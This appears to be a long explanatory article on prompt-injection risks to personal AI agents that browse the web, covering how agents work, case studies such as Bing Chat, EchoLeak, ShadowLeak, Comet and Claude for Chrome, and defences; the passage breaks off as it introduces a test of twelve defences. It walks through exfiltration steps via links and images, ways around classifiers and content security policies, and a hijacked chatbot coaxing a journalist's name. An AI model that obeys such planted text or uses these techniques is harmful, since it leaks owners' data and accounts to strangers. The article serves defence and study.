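# Security of personal AI agents that read untrusted web content

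## What a personal AI agent is, and why a web page can give it orders

A personal AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for one person (the owner), using tools and access to that person's accounts or files. It might sort the owner's email, compare prices on the web or fill in forms. Much of what it reads is untrusted content, meaning anything that neither the owner nor the developer wrote or vouched for, such as web pages, incoming mail, social media posts and documents from strangers.

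Personal AI agents pose three main risks. First, an outsider may hijack the agent by writing something it reads, then use the owner's accounts through it. Second, an outsider or the company behind the assistant may manipulate the owner through what the assistant tells them. Third, the owner may come to depend emotionally on an assistant that is persuasive and always available, even without an attacker. Most of the security research concerns the first risk, and understanding why it has been so hard to solve requires a rough idea of how an agent works.

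### The agent loop

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. A program generates text by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the end of the sequence, and running the model again. The context window is the stretch of tokens the model can take into account at once, and text outside it has no effect on the output.

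On its own, a large language model (LLM) only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program and giving it descriptions of tools, such as a web browser, a mail client or a payment form. When the model outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again. The software developer Simon Willison thinks of agents as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

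Many agents also have persistent memory, notes they keep between sessions and read again as trusted context. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes this long-term store from the active conversation, stores that last for one session, and learned patterns of tool use. The long-term store poses a particular security problem because a note that enters it today can affect an unrelated task weeks later.

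Suppose the owner types "find the cheapest flight and book it". The program adds that sentence to the context after the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and any notes from memory, such as the owner's preference for aisle seats. The model outputs a search call, and the program runs the search and appends the results. The model then outputs a call to open one of the results, and the program fetches the page, extracts its text and appends that too. The model runs on this longer context, which now contains the fares, and outputs a call to fill in the booking form with the owner's name and card details. The program submits the form.

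At the moment of that last decision the model's input is a single sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and what it computes is

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

Some of the $x$'s are the owner's words and others come from whoever wrote the fare page, but the formula has no variable for who wrote each one.

Developers do label the parts of a conversation. OpenAI's documentation for harmony, a format for laying out conversations for its models, includes an example about the weather in Tokyo. The code marks one message as the assistant's tool call and another as the tool's reply, then a single function turns the whole conversation into the tokens that the model will continue. The labels give the model a hint about where each passage came from, but they are also tokens in the same sequence. Developers train models to give weight to these labels, but the result is a learned tendency that no software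 enforces.

A database program that uses parameterised queries sends the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine can never execute the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there, argues that language models have no equivalent protection. It explains that a model only predicts the next token and has no inherent distinction between instructions and data, even when developers try to mark one off from the other. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

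The fare page might also contain, below the prices, a sentence telling AI assistants to send the traveller's passport details to a certain address. That sentence enters the context the same way the fares do. If the model then outputs a call to the mail tool, the program will run it like any other call. Chu describes the general fault as an inversion of trust. An agent should give the developer's instructions the highest priority, followed by those of the operator (the business that deploys it), then the user's, and finally anything in the environment, yet most implementations feed tool output back into the context as if it were authoritative.

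### Text that reaches the model and not the reader

The owner could look at the same fare page and see nothing odd. A browser applies the page's styling, which can hide text by making it white on a white background or shrinking it to a single pixel. An agent often reads the page through a text extractor, which ignores the styling and keeps the text in the page's code.

Adrian Saxton, who runs a multi-agent system at home, tested this on a small scale in September 2026. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) reports that he published a fake council page about garden-waste-style bin subscriptions, priced at £52 a year, and planted six instructions in it for AI assistants. These included instructions to run a command, send his configuration files to an outside address, and tell the owner that the subscription was free. Two of the six never reached a model because the extractor dropped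 the code comment and the image's alternative text that contained them. The other four arrived as ordinary page text. Three of these were invisible to a human visitor (a block hidden by the page's styling, white text on white, and a one-pixel element), and the fourth was a visible note to AI assistants.

Saxton then asked about the bins in three ways: from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could write files, run commands and send email. All three gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. He checked for new files, tasks, sent mail and extra agents, and found none. This is one person's test of one page on his own system, so it yields no attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal). It does separate whether hidden text reaches the model from whether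 the model obeys it, which people often confuse. Saxton puts little weight on the model's refusal to obey. "A refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control", he writes. He relies on a program outside the model that stops an agent from writing, sending or running commands once it has read a page.

A test a few months earlier had the opposite result. The browser company Brave asked Tabstack, a Mozilla service through which AI agents browse the web, to summarise a page on which Brave had placed invisible text. According to Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, instead of producing the summary, the agent followed the hidden text to a form on another site, filled it with the user's message and the conversation so far, and submitted it without asking for confirmation. Mozilla had confirmed a fix by June 2026, and Brave verified it. Brave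 found the same weakness in Cotypist, an autocomplete program whose model runs entirely on the user's own computer, so running a model locally does not remove the weakness if the model still reads untrusted text. The harm in Cotypist was limited to bad suggestions because the program cannot act by itself.

### Direct and indirect injection, and the confused deputy

This kind of attack is called prompt injection, a name that dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection, the database attack that parameterised queries prevent. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the application, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places an instruction in untrusted content so that a model reading the content for someone else will follow the instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues,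 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser took in instructions from the page the user had open, even when the user could not see them.

Who wrote the text matters more here than who delivered it. Greshake and colleagues also describe a trick in which a website secretly adds an instruction to text that a visitor copies and pastes into a chatbot. The visitor is the victim of this attack, despite having entered the instruction, because someone else wrote it.

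Both forms differ from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into producing something its developer forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them. For a personal agent that is a serious mistake, because prompt injection harms the agent's owner.

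Security engineers have long called a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority a "confused deputy". The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics in that directory. The company's billing file was in the same place. The compiler also let each user choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

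The compiler had authority from both the company and the user who ran it, but no way to state which it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was for the user to pass the compiler a "capability" instead of a bare file name. A capability both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so a user without the right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass.

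The agent on the fare page is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler. It holds the owner's authority over a mailbox and a payment card, and a stranger supplies the request. Each step may be something the owner has allowed in general, such as reading or sending mail, so a simple permission check would pass it. David C makes the same comparison but thinks language models are worse off than the compiler, because engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, while he calls a model "inherently confusable". He thinks designers should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the agent can then do. If the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be a poor choice for the task.

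### Who attacks, and what they can see

A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they can do and know, and what they want. Chu describes attackers by their position, knowledge and goal, and by whether they attack once or persist.

The usual attacker of a personal agent is an outsider who has no access to the owner's devices or the developer's systems, but who can write text that the agent may read. Anyone can publish a web page and use search-engine tricks to make it rank, or post on a social network, and wait for an agent to read it. Anyone who knows an email address can send text directly to an agent that reads that inbox. Outsiders have more ways to attack the 2026 agents that run all day and install skills (packages of instructions and sometimes code), of which OpenClaw is the best known.

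Such an attacker usually cannot see the owner's request, the developer's instructions or the notes in memory, and may not know which tools a given agent has. But they can often sign up for the same product and test attacks on their own copy, and they can see whatever an agent sends to a server they control. Greshake and colleagues observed that an attacker may not need to spell out the steps, since a model given a goal can work them out. David C still expects attackers to need several tries to get an attack right, and recommends that defenders watch for failed tool calls as an early sign.

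Not every instruction to an AI reader is an attack. In the autumn of 2026, Saxton came across two sources that addressed AI readers directly. One was a vendor's technical documentation, which told any AI reading it to fetch an index file first. That instruction was probably meant to be helpful, but an agent that follows such instructions is still following a stranger. How often the public web carries malicious instructions is a separate, empirical question.

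Greshake and colleagues found that most of the standard categories of computer security threats also apply to agents. An injected instruction could make an agent leak private data, recommend a fraudulent site, or stop working. An agent that both reads and sends email could pass the instruction on to its owner's contacts, as a computer worm does. If the instruction makes the agent copy it into memory, it could persist after the session ends.

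### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison proposed a simple test for one of these harms, data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to send the data out (exfiltration). Willison interprets exfiltration broadly, because an agent can put stolen text in the address of a web request, an image it loads, or a link it offers its owner to click.

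The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An agent with no private data has nothing to steal, though private data includes the conversation itself, which is what leaked in Brave's test. An agent that reads only vetted sources never receives the attacker's instruction. An agent with no outward channel may obey the instruction, but it can't send the data to the attacker.

But "find the cheapest flight and book it" seems to need all three. The agent has to read fares on the open web, use the owner's name and card, and communicate with the outside to make the booking. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design guideline that builds on the trifecta, works through an example of such a travel assistant. Meta lets the assistant use the web and personal data but restricts its outside communication. A person must confirm every reservation or payment, and the agent may open only addresses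 that trusted sources return, never ones it has composed itself.

Agents can also do harm without stealing data. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, concedes that his trifecta covers only exfiltration. He welcomes Meta's broader version of the third element, "change state or communicate externally". Changing state includes deleting files, buying a ticket or posting a message. Meta's rule is that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the three properties in any session until someone can reliably detect injections.

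Even this left a gap, which Willison pointed out in an update in his series *Prompt injection*. Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input combined with the power to change state, but an agent with those two properties can do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the private-data element was meant to cover any sensitive system, so that an agent without it could change only things that do not matter much. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk", which seems more accurate. Meta also acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still pass misinformation to its owner.

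### Manipulation, and dependence without an attacker

The second risk is misinformation in the agent's answer. Even if the flight agent had every outward channel closed and could only make recommendations, text on a page might still lead it to leave out the cheapest airline. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that a hijacked search assistant could hide sources, insert undisclosed advertising or summarise a document wrongly, and that people may believe it because it sounds confident and they take it to be impartial. The danger grows when the answer is hard to check, as with a long document or one in a foreign language.

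Some influence of this kind is acceptable. If the assistant points out that a flight costing £40 more lands before the owner's meeting, it is persuading with a reason the owner can assess and reject. Manipulation works by deception or by exploiting a weakness. A false claim that one seat remains is manipulation, and so is a true remark timed to catch the owner when tired and anxious about the trip. Selective truth is a harder case, but if the assistant shows two accurate fares and silently drops eight cheaper ones, it misleads the owner, and that is manipulation too. A rough test is whether the influence would still sway the owner if they knew exactly how it worked.

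The distinction matters in practice because security controls mostly monitor what the agent does, while a manipulated owner takes the harmful action themselves. Meta's requirement that a human confirm each booking offers little protection if that human has already been misled about the fares. The manipulator could be a criminal or the company that runs the assistant, which has its own interests in what the owner buys or believes.

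Emotional dependence is reliance on an assistant for comfort or companionship that the person finds hard to reduce, or that displaces other support. It can develop without a criminal or a scheming company. Even if an assistant refused every injected instruction, kept every secret and told its owner nothing false, the owner might still come to confide in it instead of calling a friend.

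## 2022 to 2025: from misled chatbots to hijacked browsers and inboxes

Hijacking was the first of the three risks to draw attention, although there was still little to hijack. In 2022 developers were building small products on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. These products joined a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed and sent both to the model as one piece of text. On 11 September the prompt engineer Riley Goodside published examples of how this could go wrong. In the first, the fixed instruction was to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside expanded the fixed instruction to warn that the text might contain tricks.

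The next day, Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He hoped for an interface that would take the instruction and the data separately, as parameterised queries do, but a reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such inputs and was still vulnerable. Goodside suggested putting the user's text in quotation marks to mark it as data, and Brian Mastenbrook found a way around this. Some people proposed asking a second model whether an injection had taken place, but Marco Buono produced an input that also made the second model answer no. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

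People exploited the weakness almost at once. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work. Users got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. This embarrassed the startup but did no further damage, because the bot could only post replies.

*Ignore previous prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) showed that GPT-3 and applications built on it were vulnerable to two kinds of attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a later attack, summarises them as goal hijacking, which makes the model carry out the attacker's task, and prompt leaking, which extracts hidden instructions or data. These attacks were all direct injections, and the victim was usually the company whose bot misbehaved.

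### Indirect injection against Bing Chat

In 2023 Greshake and colleagues studied indirect injection. Their attacker is the outsider described earlier, who can only leave text where the application will retrieve it. The attack may affect anyone who comes across the text, or be aimed at a chosen group, such as people who search for a certain topic. A short instruction in an otherwise ordinary page can start the attack by directing the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere, which the user never sees.

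The team built its own chat applications on GPT-4 and an earlier OpenAI model, with tools for searching, opening web pages, reading and sending email, reading an address book and storing notes. The tools returned only prepared content. The team also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. They opened local files in the Edge browser with the chat sidebar switched on, to avoid planting anything on the public web that other people's chatbots might retrieve.

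In one of the Bing Chat demonstrations, planted text told the chatbot to find out the user's real name. The team's scenario was a government trying to identify journalists or whistle-blowers. A tester asked about tomorrow's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the tester's plans for the day, their work and, on learning that they were a journalist, whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" community with an access code supposedly generated from that name. The planted text told the model to be persuasive and avoid suspicion but suggested no technique or topic, so the model came up with the small talk and flattery itself. If a user declined to give a name, Bing Chat could ask again later in the conversation. Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* quotes the team's summary that the attack silently turned the chatbot into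 a "Social Engineer".

Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six classes: information gathering, fraud, malware, intrusion, manipulated content and loss of availability. In the fraud test, Bing Chat told the tester that they had won a gift card and had to verify their account to claim it, and added on its own that the offer would soon expire. In the malware tests, Bing Chat included a malicious link among its ordinary suggestions for further reading, and one of the team's mock email assistants forwarded the injection to the people in its address book. In the intrusion tests, which also used mock applications, one assistant fetched new instructions from the attacker's server each time the user made a request. Another stored the injection in its notes and, after a reset, followed it again when the user asked it to read the notes.

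The manipulated content was more varied. Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Planted instructions to leave out *The New York Times* made it drop the newspaper from its news summary. When the tester asked why, it searched for evidence against the newspaper, and in one session it cited an article about the *Times* losing its Twitter verification badge as proof that the newspaper had lost credibility. Attacks on availability made the chatbot time out or search for garbled words, after which it sometimes invented an answer and cited the useless results.

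These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but the team gave no success rates, explaining that conversations that change with every reply are hard to score. They did report that the planted text was easy to write and often worked on the first attempt. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes programmers' code, was less reliable and lost much of its effect inside larger programs. They also noticed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, yet followed the same kind of text when it came from a web page. Any filter Microsoft applied to user input seemed not to cover what the model retrieved. The team reported its findings to OpenAI and Microsoft.

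### How a link or an image carries data out

A hijacked chatbot that has learned a name still has to pass it to the attacker. From 2023 onwards researchers repeatedly found that an ordinary web address would do. An address names a server and can carry further text after the server's name, which is how a search site receives a query. Whoever requests the address sends all of it, and as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. The theft runs as follows:

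1. The attacker sets up a web server that records every address requested from it.
2. Planted text instructs the model to compose an address on that server and to append something private, such as a passport number from the conversation.
3. The model puts the address into its answer, either as a link or as the location of an image.
4. The owner clicks the link, or the owner's browser requests the image in order to display it.
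5. The attacker reads the passport number in the server's log.

The image is the more dangerous of the two because browsers load images automatically, and it can be a single pixel, too small for the owner to notice. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found this weakness in Microsoft's chatbot. *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains that a user comment or an advertisement on a page could trigger it. Roman Samoilenko found the same weakness in ChatGPT. His attack, which Willison (2023) described in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, used the copy-and-paste trick from the previous section to get the instruction into the conversation.

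Vendors disagreed about whether this was their problem. Rehberger reported the leak in Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on 12 July 2023, and Anthropic closed the report two weeks later. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Claude's interface no longer loaded such images automatically but asked the user to click a button first. This stopped the automatic leak, but a user could still click. According to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps*, OpenAI had heard of the same weakness on 9 April and had first answered "won't fix". It began to act only in December. Willison (2023) noted in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* that ChatGPT then checked each image's address before deciding whether to show it, rather than blocking images from outside servers outright. He found this arrangement "a bit weird".

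Even after the chat window is fixed, data can leak through other programs that request addresses without a click. Slack and Discord fetch any link posted in a conversation to show a preview. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, relayed Rehberger's warning that a hijacked chatbot could leak data by posting a link there. The security company PromptArmor later reported that OpenClaw, used through the messaging app Telegram, was vulnerable to this by default. OpenAI has since moved its defence to outgoing requests. Its *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check that looks for addresses carrying information from the conversation to a third party, then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation or blocks the request.

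### EchoLeak: one email and no click

Greshake and colleagues wanted to test Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2023 but had no access. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's mail, files and chat messages and adding whatever seems relevant to the model's context. Only employees can use Copilot, but an outsider can add text to what it searches by emailing one of them. In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security privately told Microsoft that an attacker could steal data by sending one such email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and it was later catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

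The attack is called "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click anything in it. It began when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot's search brought the email into its context. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the team made retrieval more likely by writing a long message about many workplace topics, so that some passage would match whatever the employee asked. Instructions in the email told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the address of an image, which the browser then requested.

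The researchers got past several of Microsoft's safeguards in turn. A classifier, a separate program trained to recognise injected instructions, screened incoming text. The researchers worded their email as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through. Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter recognised only some of the ways to write a link in the formatting language. A link that got through still needed the employee to click it. The filter had the same gap for images, which load without a click, but the browser was the next obstacle.

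Copilot's web page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The list included several of Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's server. Some of those services would fetch any address on request. The researchers first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams, Microsoft's chat product, that worked without an invitation. The browser contacted Microsoft's server, as the policy allowed, and that server contacted the attacker's with the stolen data in the address. Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the employee, but the email asked the "recipient" not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

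Most of these failures were ordinary software faults that engineers can fix once they are reported, but the classifier's failure is harder to fix. Ravia observes that the email's instructions could easily have been meant for a person, which makes them inherently difficult to detect, though he does not think it impossible. His company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but his observation follows directly from how the email worked.

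According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft completed its fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had to do nothing. The details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. EchoLeak worked against a widely used product, but there are no reports of anyone other than its discoverers carrying it out.

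Writers disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral write that people largely considered prompt injection theoretical before it. That is hard to reconcile with the image leaks that Rehberger and others had demonstrated two years earlier, and Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower and more convincing claim that in earlier attacks, either the user had to point the chatbot at a malicious page or the attacker could take only a little data, whereas with EchoLeak an outsider could choose a victim, send a message and wait.

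ShadowLeak, another email attack in 2025, left even less for the victim to see. It worked against Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web at length to answer a question, when the owner had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to look up sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, where the agent ran, so the owner's browser and an employer's monitoring software on the owner's computer might not record it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* dates the report to June, the fix to early August and the confirmation to September, and finds no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

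### Comet: a browser that uses the owner's accounts

Copilot could read a great deal but do little except answer, while the AI browsers that companies launched in 2025 could also act. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, gave its Comet browser an assistant that could open pages, click and type in the owner's logged-in accounts. Before launching Comet, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack it. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes several attacks from April 2025. In each, the owner asked for a summary of a page, and the assistant sent the contents of the owner's Gmail to the attacker's server.

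In one of these attacks, the page claimed that its text was split across several addresses and that a reader had to collect and join the pieces. One of the addresses led to the owner's Gmail. Other pages imitated a security check, a system message or a correction from the user. Whether the assistant obeyed a page or recognised it as fraudulent depended on small differences in wording that the auditors had not intended to matter. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credited the audit with helping to close these gaps before launch.

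On 25 July 2025 Brave reported another attack of this kind to Perplexity. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes Brave's demonstration. The instructions were in a Reddit comment, hidden behind a spoiler tag. When the owner opened the discussion and clicked the button to summarise the page, the assistant went to the owner's Perplexity account page and read the email address there. It started a new login with that address, so Perplexity emailed a one-time code. The assistant opened Gmail, where the owner was already logged in, and read the code. Then it posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could read both and take over the Perplexity account.

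The attacker in this demonstration did not need their own website or server because Reddit hosted the instructions and carried the stolen code. Reddit had done nothing wrong, and a rule that keeps an agent away from disreputable sites would not have helped.

Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and issued a fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. Brave's test on 13 August suggested that a further fix worked, and it published the details on 20 August. It then added a note that more testing had shown the problem was not fully solved. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications saying the opposite: "This vulnerability is fixed." Brave makes a competing browser and was building its own agent, so it is not a neutral critic. But in October it demonstrated another attack on Comet, using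 a feature that let users ask questions about screenshots. Willison reported that Brave hid text in an image so faintly that a person could not see it, and the model still read it as an instruction. On 22 October Perplexity's own security team wrote that prompt injection remained an unsolved problem. That can be consistent with the company's earlier statement, since a company can block one prompt injection attack without preventing others. Brave presented its attack as a proof of concept and reported no victims.

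### Why the same-origin policy does not help

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents code from one origin (roughly, the site that a piece of content comes from) from reading another origin's content. Without this policy, it would be reckless to log in to anything while visiting unfamiliar websites. If the owner has a fare-comparison site open in one tab and Gmail in another, and a script on the fare site tries to read the inbox, the browser blocks it.

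A browser agent can carry data from one site to another without breaking the same-origin policy. It opens Gmail as the owner would, and Gmail shows the inbox because the owner is logged in. It then goes to another site and enters what it read into a form, which is also normal user behavior. The data moves between the sites through the model's context, where the policy does not apply, so no script has to read across origins. Chaikin and Sahib call the policy "effectively useless" against an agent that follows a page's instructions.

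*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes two more protections that fail similarly. Websites that publish users' comments strip out anything a browser could run as code, but an injection is plain text, so it stays in. Browsers also display the site's address and hold back some sensitive operations until someone clicks, but these measures assume a human is present and offer little protection when the agent does the clicking.

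Staying on reputable sites also protects an agent less than it seems to, because a web page usually contains material from many parties. Iqbal cites figures showing that 92 per cent of pages include third-party content and that the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 third parties. When a third party's script adds something to a page, the browser treats the result as the site's own. Iqbal traced who had created each element on 1,270 pages and found that the browser's usual method attributes 58.7 per cent of the third-party elements to the site itself. An agent that relied on this method to identify who wrote the text it was reading would often be wrong.

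### Claude for Chrome in 2026

Anthropic announced its own browser agent, an extension called Claude for Chrome, in August 2025. It first offered the extension by invitation, with long warnings about prompt injection. Two days before the announcement, Willison had written that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed". He recalled this in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), but gave Anthropic credit for the warnings.

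In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the news site The Next Web, reported that the company Manifold Security had found a way for another browser extension to make the extension read its owner's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The attacking extension must be able to run a script on Claude's website, claude.ai, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site that examined the code itself. Constantin writes, less precisely, that any extension could do it.

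Manifold's finding followed an incomplete fix. In April the security company LayerX had shown that Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, even one injected by another extension, because it checked where a script was running but not where it came from. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed and reported it on 27 April, and CyberScoop dates Anthropic's partial fix to 6 May. After the fix, an outside script could no longer write its own instructions for Claude and could only choose from nine fixed tasks, three of which read the owner's mail, latest document and calendar. But as Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains, the fix did not restrict who could request those tasks. The extension started a task whenever it registered a click on a certain button, without checking whether a person had clicked, and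 a script could fake the click in six lines of code.

By default, Claude for Chrome needed the owner's approval before reading anything, but it skipped this step if the owner had switched on "Act without asking". Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with the default setting and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on. It also found that the extension's side panel would skip approvals if the panel's own address contained a certain setting. Outsiders could not set this directly, but another bug might let them.

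Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the first problem, and only the extension itself used the second, for tasks the owner had told it to run unattended. On 7 July, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged, eight releases after the version it had first tested. The Hacker News independently confirmed this and found no patch as of 14 July. Both outlets describe a demonstration, and neither reports a theft from a real owner.

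Constantin presents the finding as one of four July attacks with the same underlying flaw. That is fair in the broad sense of Hardy's confused deputy, since a program with the owner's authority again acted for someone else. Manifold goes further and classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term because the mistake is in ordinary code. The rogue extension does not write an instruction into anything the model reads, and the attack works whichever Claude model the owner selects. Manifold says one added line would reject the fake clicks.

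The test described earlier is better evidence that the original flaw persisted. In May 2026, Brave hijacked Mozilla's Tabstack through a page the agent was meant to summarise, using a method that had hardly changed since the Bing Chat demonstrations three years before. Tabstack has a setting that lets developers describe limits on the agent's behaviour in plain language, but it is off by default. The agent's reasoning log, which Brave published, shows no sign that the agent registered a conflict between the hidden text and the user's request. It treated filling in the attacker's form as a step towards the summary.

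## Teaching models to resist, and testing them against attackers who adapt

Most early defences against mistakes like Tabstack's either made the model better at telling an attacker's instructions from the owner's request or screened what the model read. Both approaches leave the agent with all its tools and permissions, so its security depends on how rarely the defences fail.

### Markers, ranks and training

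The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text and tells the model which to follow. Prompt sandwiching repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), both rest on the idea that attackers succeed by distracting the model from the owner's task, so the prompt should make that task clearer. But an injection can present the attacker's request as part of the owner's task. For example, an attacker could write in a calendar entry that the assistant must email an organiser before it can see the guest list. A model focused on getting the list then has a reason to send the email.

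Other defences change the model. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to rank instructions by source. A developer writes example conversations in which, for example, instructions on a web page conflict with the owner's, and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source. This assumes the model can tell where each passage came from, but the labels marking the source are only tokens, and an attacker can write text that sounds like a message from the developer.

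StruQ (short for structured queries) also dates from 2024 and comes closest to the interface Willison had hoped for in 2022. It splits the prompt into an instruction part and a data part, separated by reserved markers that a program removes from the data. Its developers then train the model to answer only the instruction part. Removing the markers guarantees that an outsider can't forge one, but not that the model will ignore instructions in the data part, because both parts still enter the model as one sequence.

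In adversarial training, the developer collects or generates attacks and trains the model to continue the owner's task despite them. Meta SecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, was trained this way. The method relies on future attacks resembling the training attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed as soon as attackers adapted. Meaningful gains came only when researchers searched for new attacks on the model throughout its training.

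A detector, like the classifier that screened Copilot's mail, blocks text that seems to contain an injection. Developers like detectors because they can add one without retraining the agent. But detectors depend on injections looking different from ordinary text, and the EchoLeak email did not. Two variants use a hidden check instead. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the suspect text, then raises an alarm if the model fails to repeat the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the owner's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted text.

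### How benchmarks score an agent

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces published in 2024. Each case pairs a task from the owner with a task from an attacker, such as sending an email to a stranger. The software plants the attacker's text in a reply from one of the agent's tools, then checks which tasks the agent completed. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's tasks that the agent completed, and utility is the share of the owner's tasks. Utility matters because an agent could get a perfect security score by refusing to read anything.

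WASP applies the same approach to web agents. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it as a test in realistic, working web environments against an attacker with limited powers, with results measured against the user's task. Their own benchmark, StakeBench, places injections in the reviews, ratings and product details of a simulated shop. They tested two browser agents, each running on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 3,168 attacked runs. Indirect injections succeeded in 42 to 69 per cent of runs, depending on the agent and model. Attacks on the shopper worked about half the time and mostly left the shopper's task intact, so a shopper who checked only that the right item had arrived would often miss them.

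AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks. A defence can do well against them because its developers trained or tuned it on similar text. A real attacker, however, can rewrite a message that fails. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence being tested. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50 per cent.

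### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a larger test of twelve defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection: Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, StruQ, Meta SecAlign, Data Sentinel, MELON and four detectors. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks.

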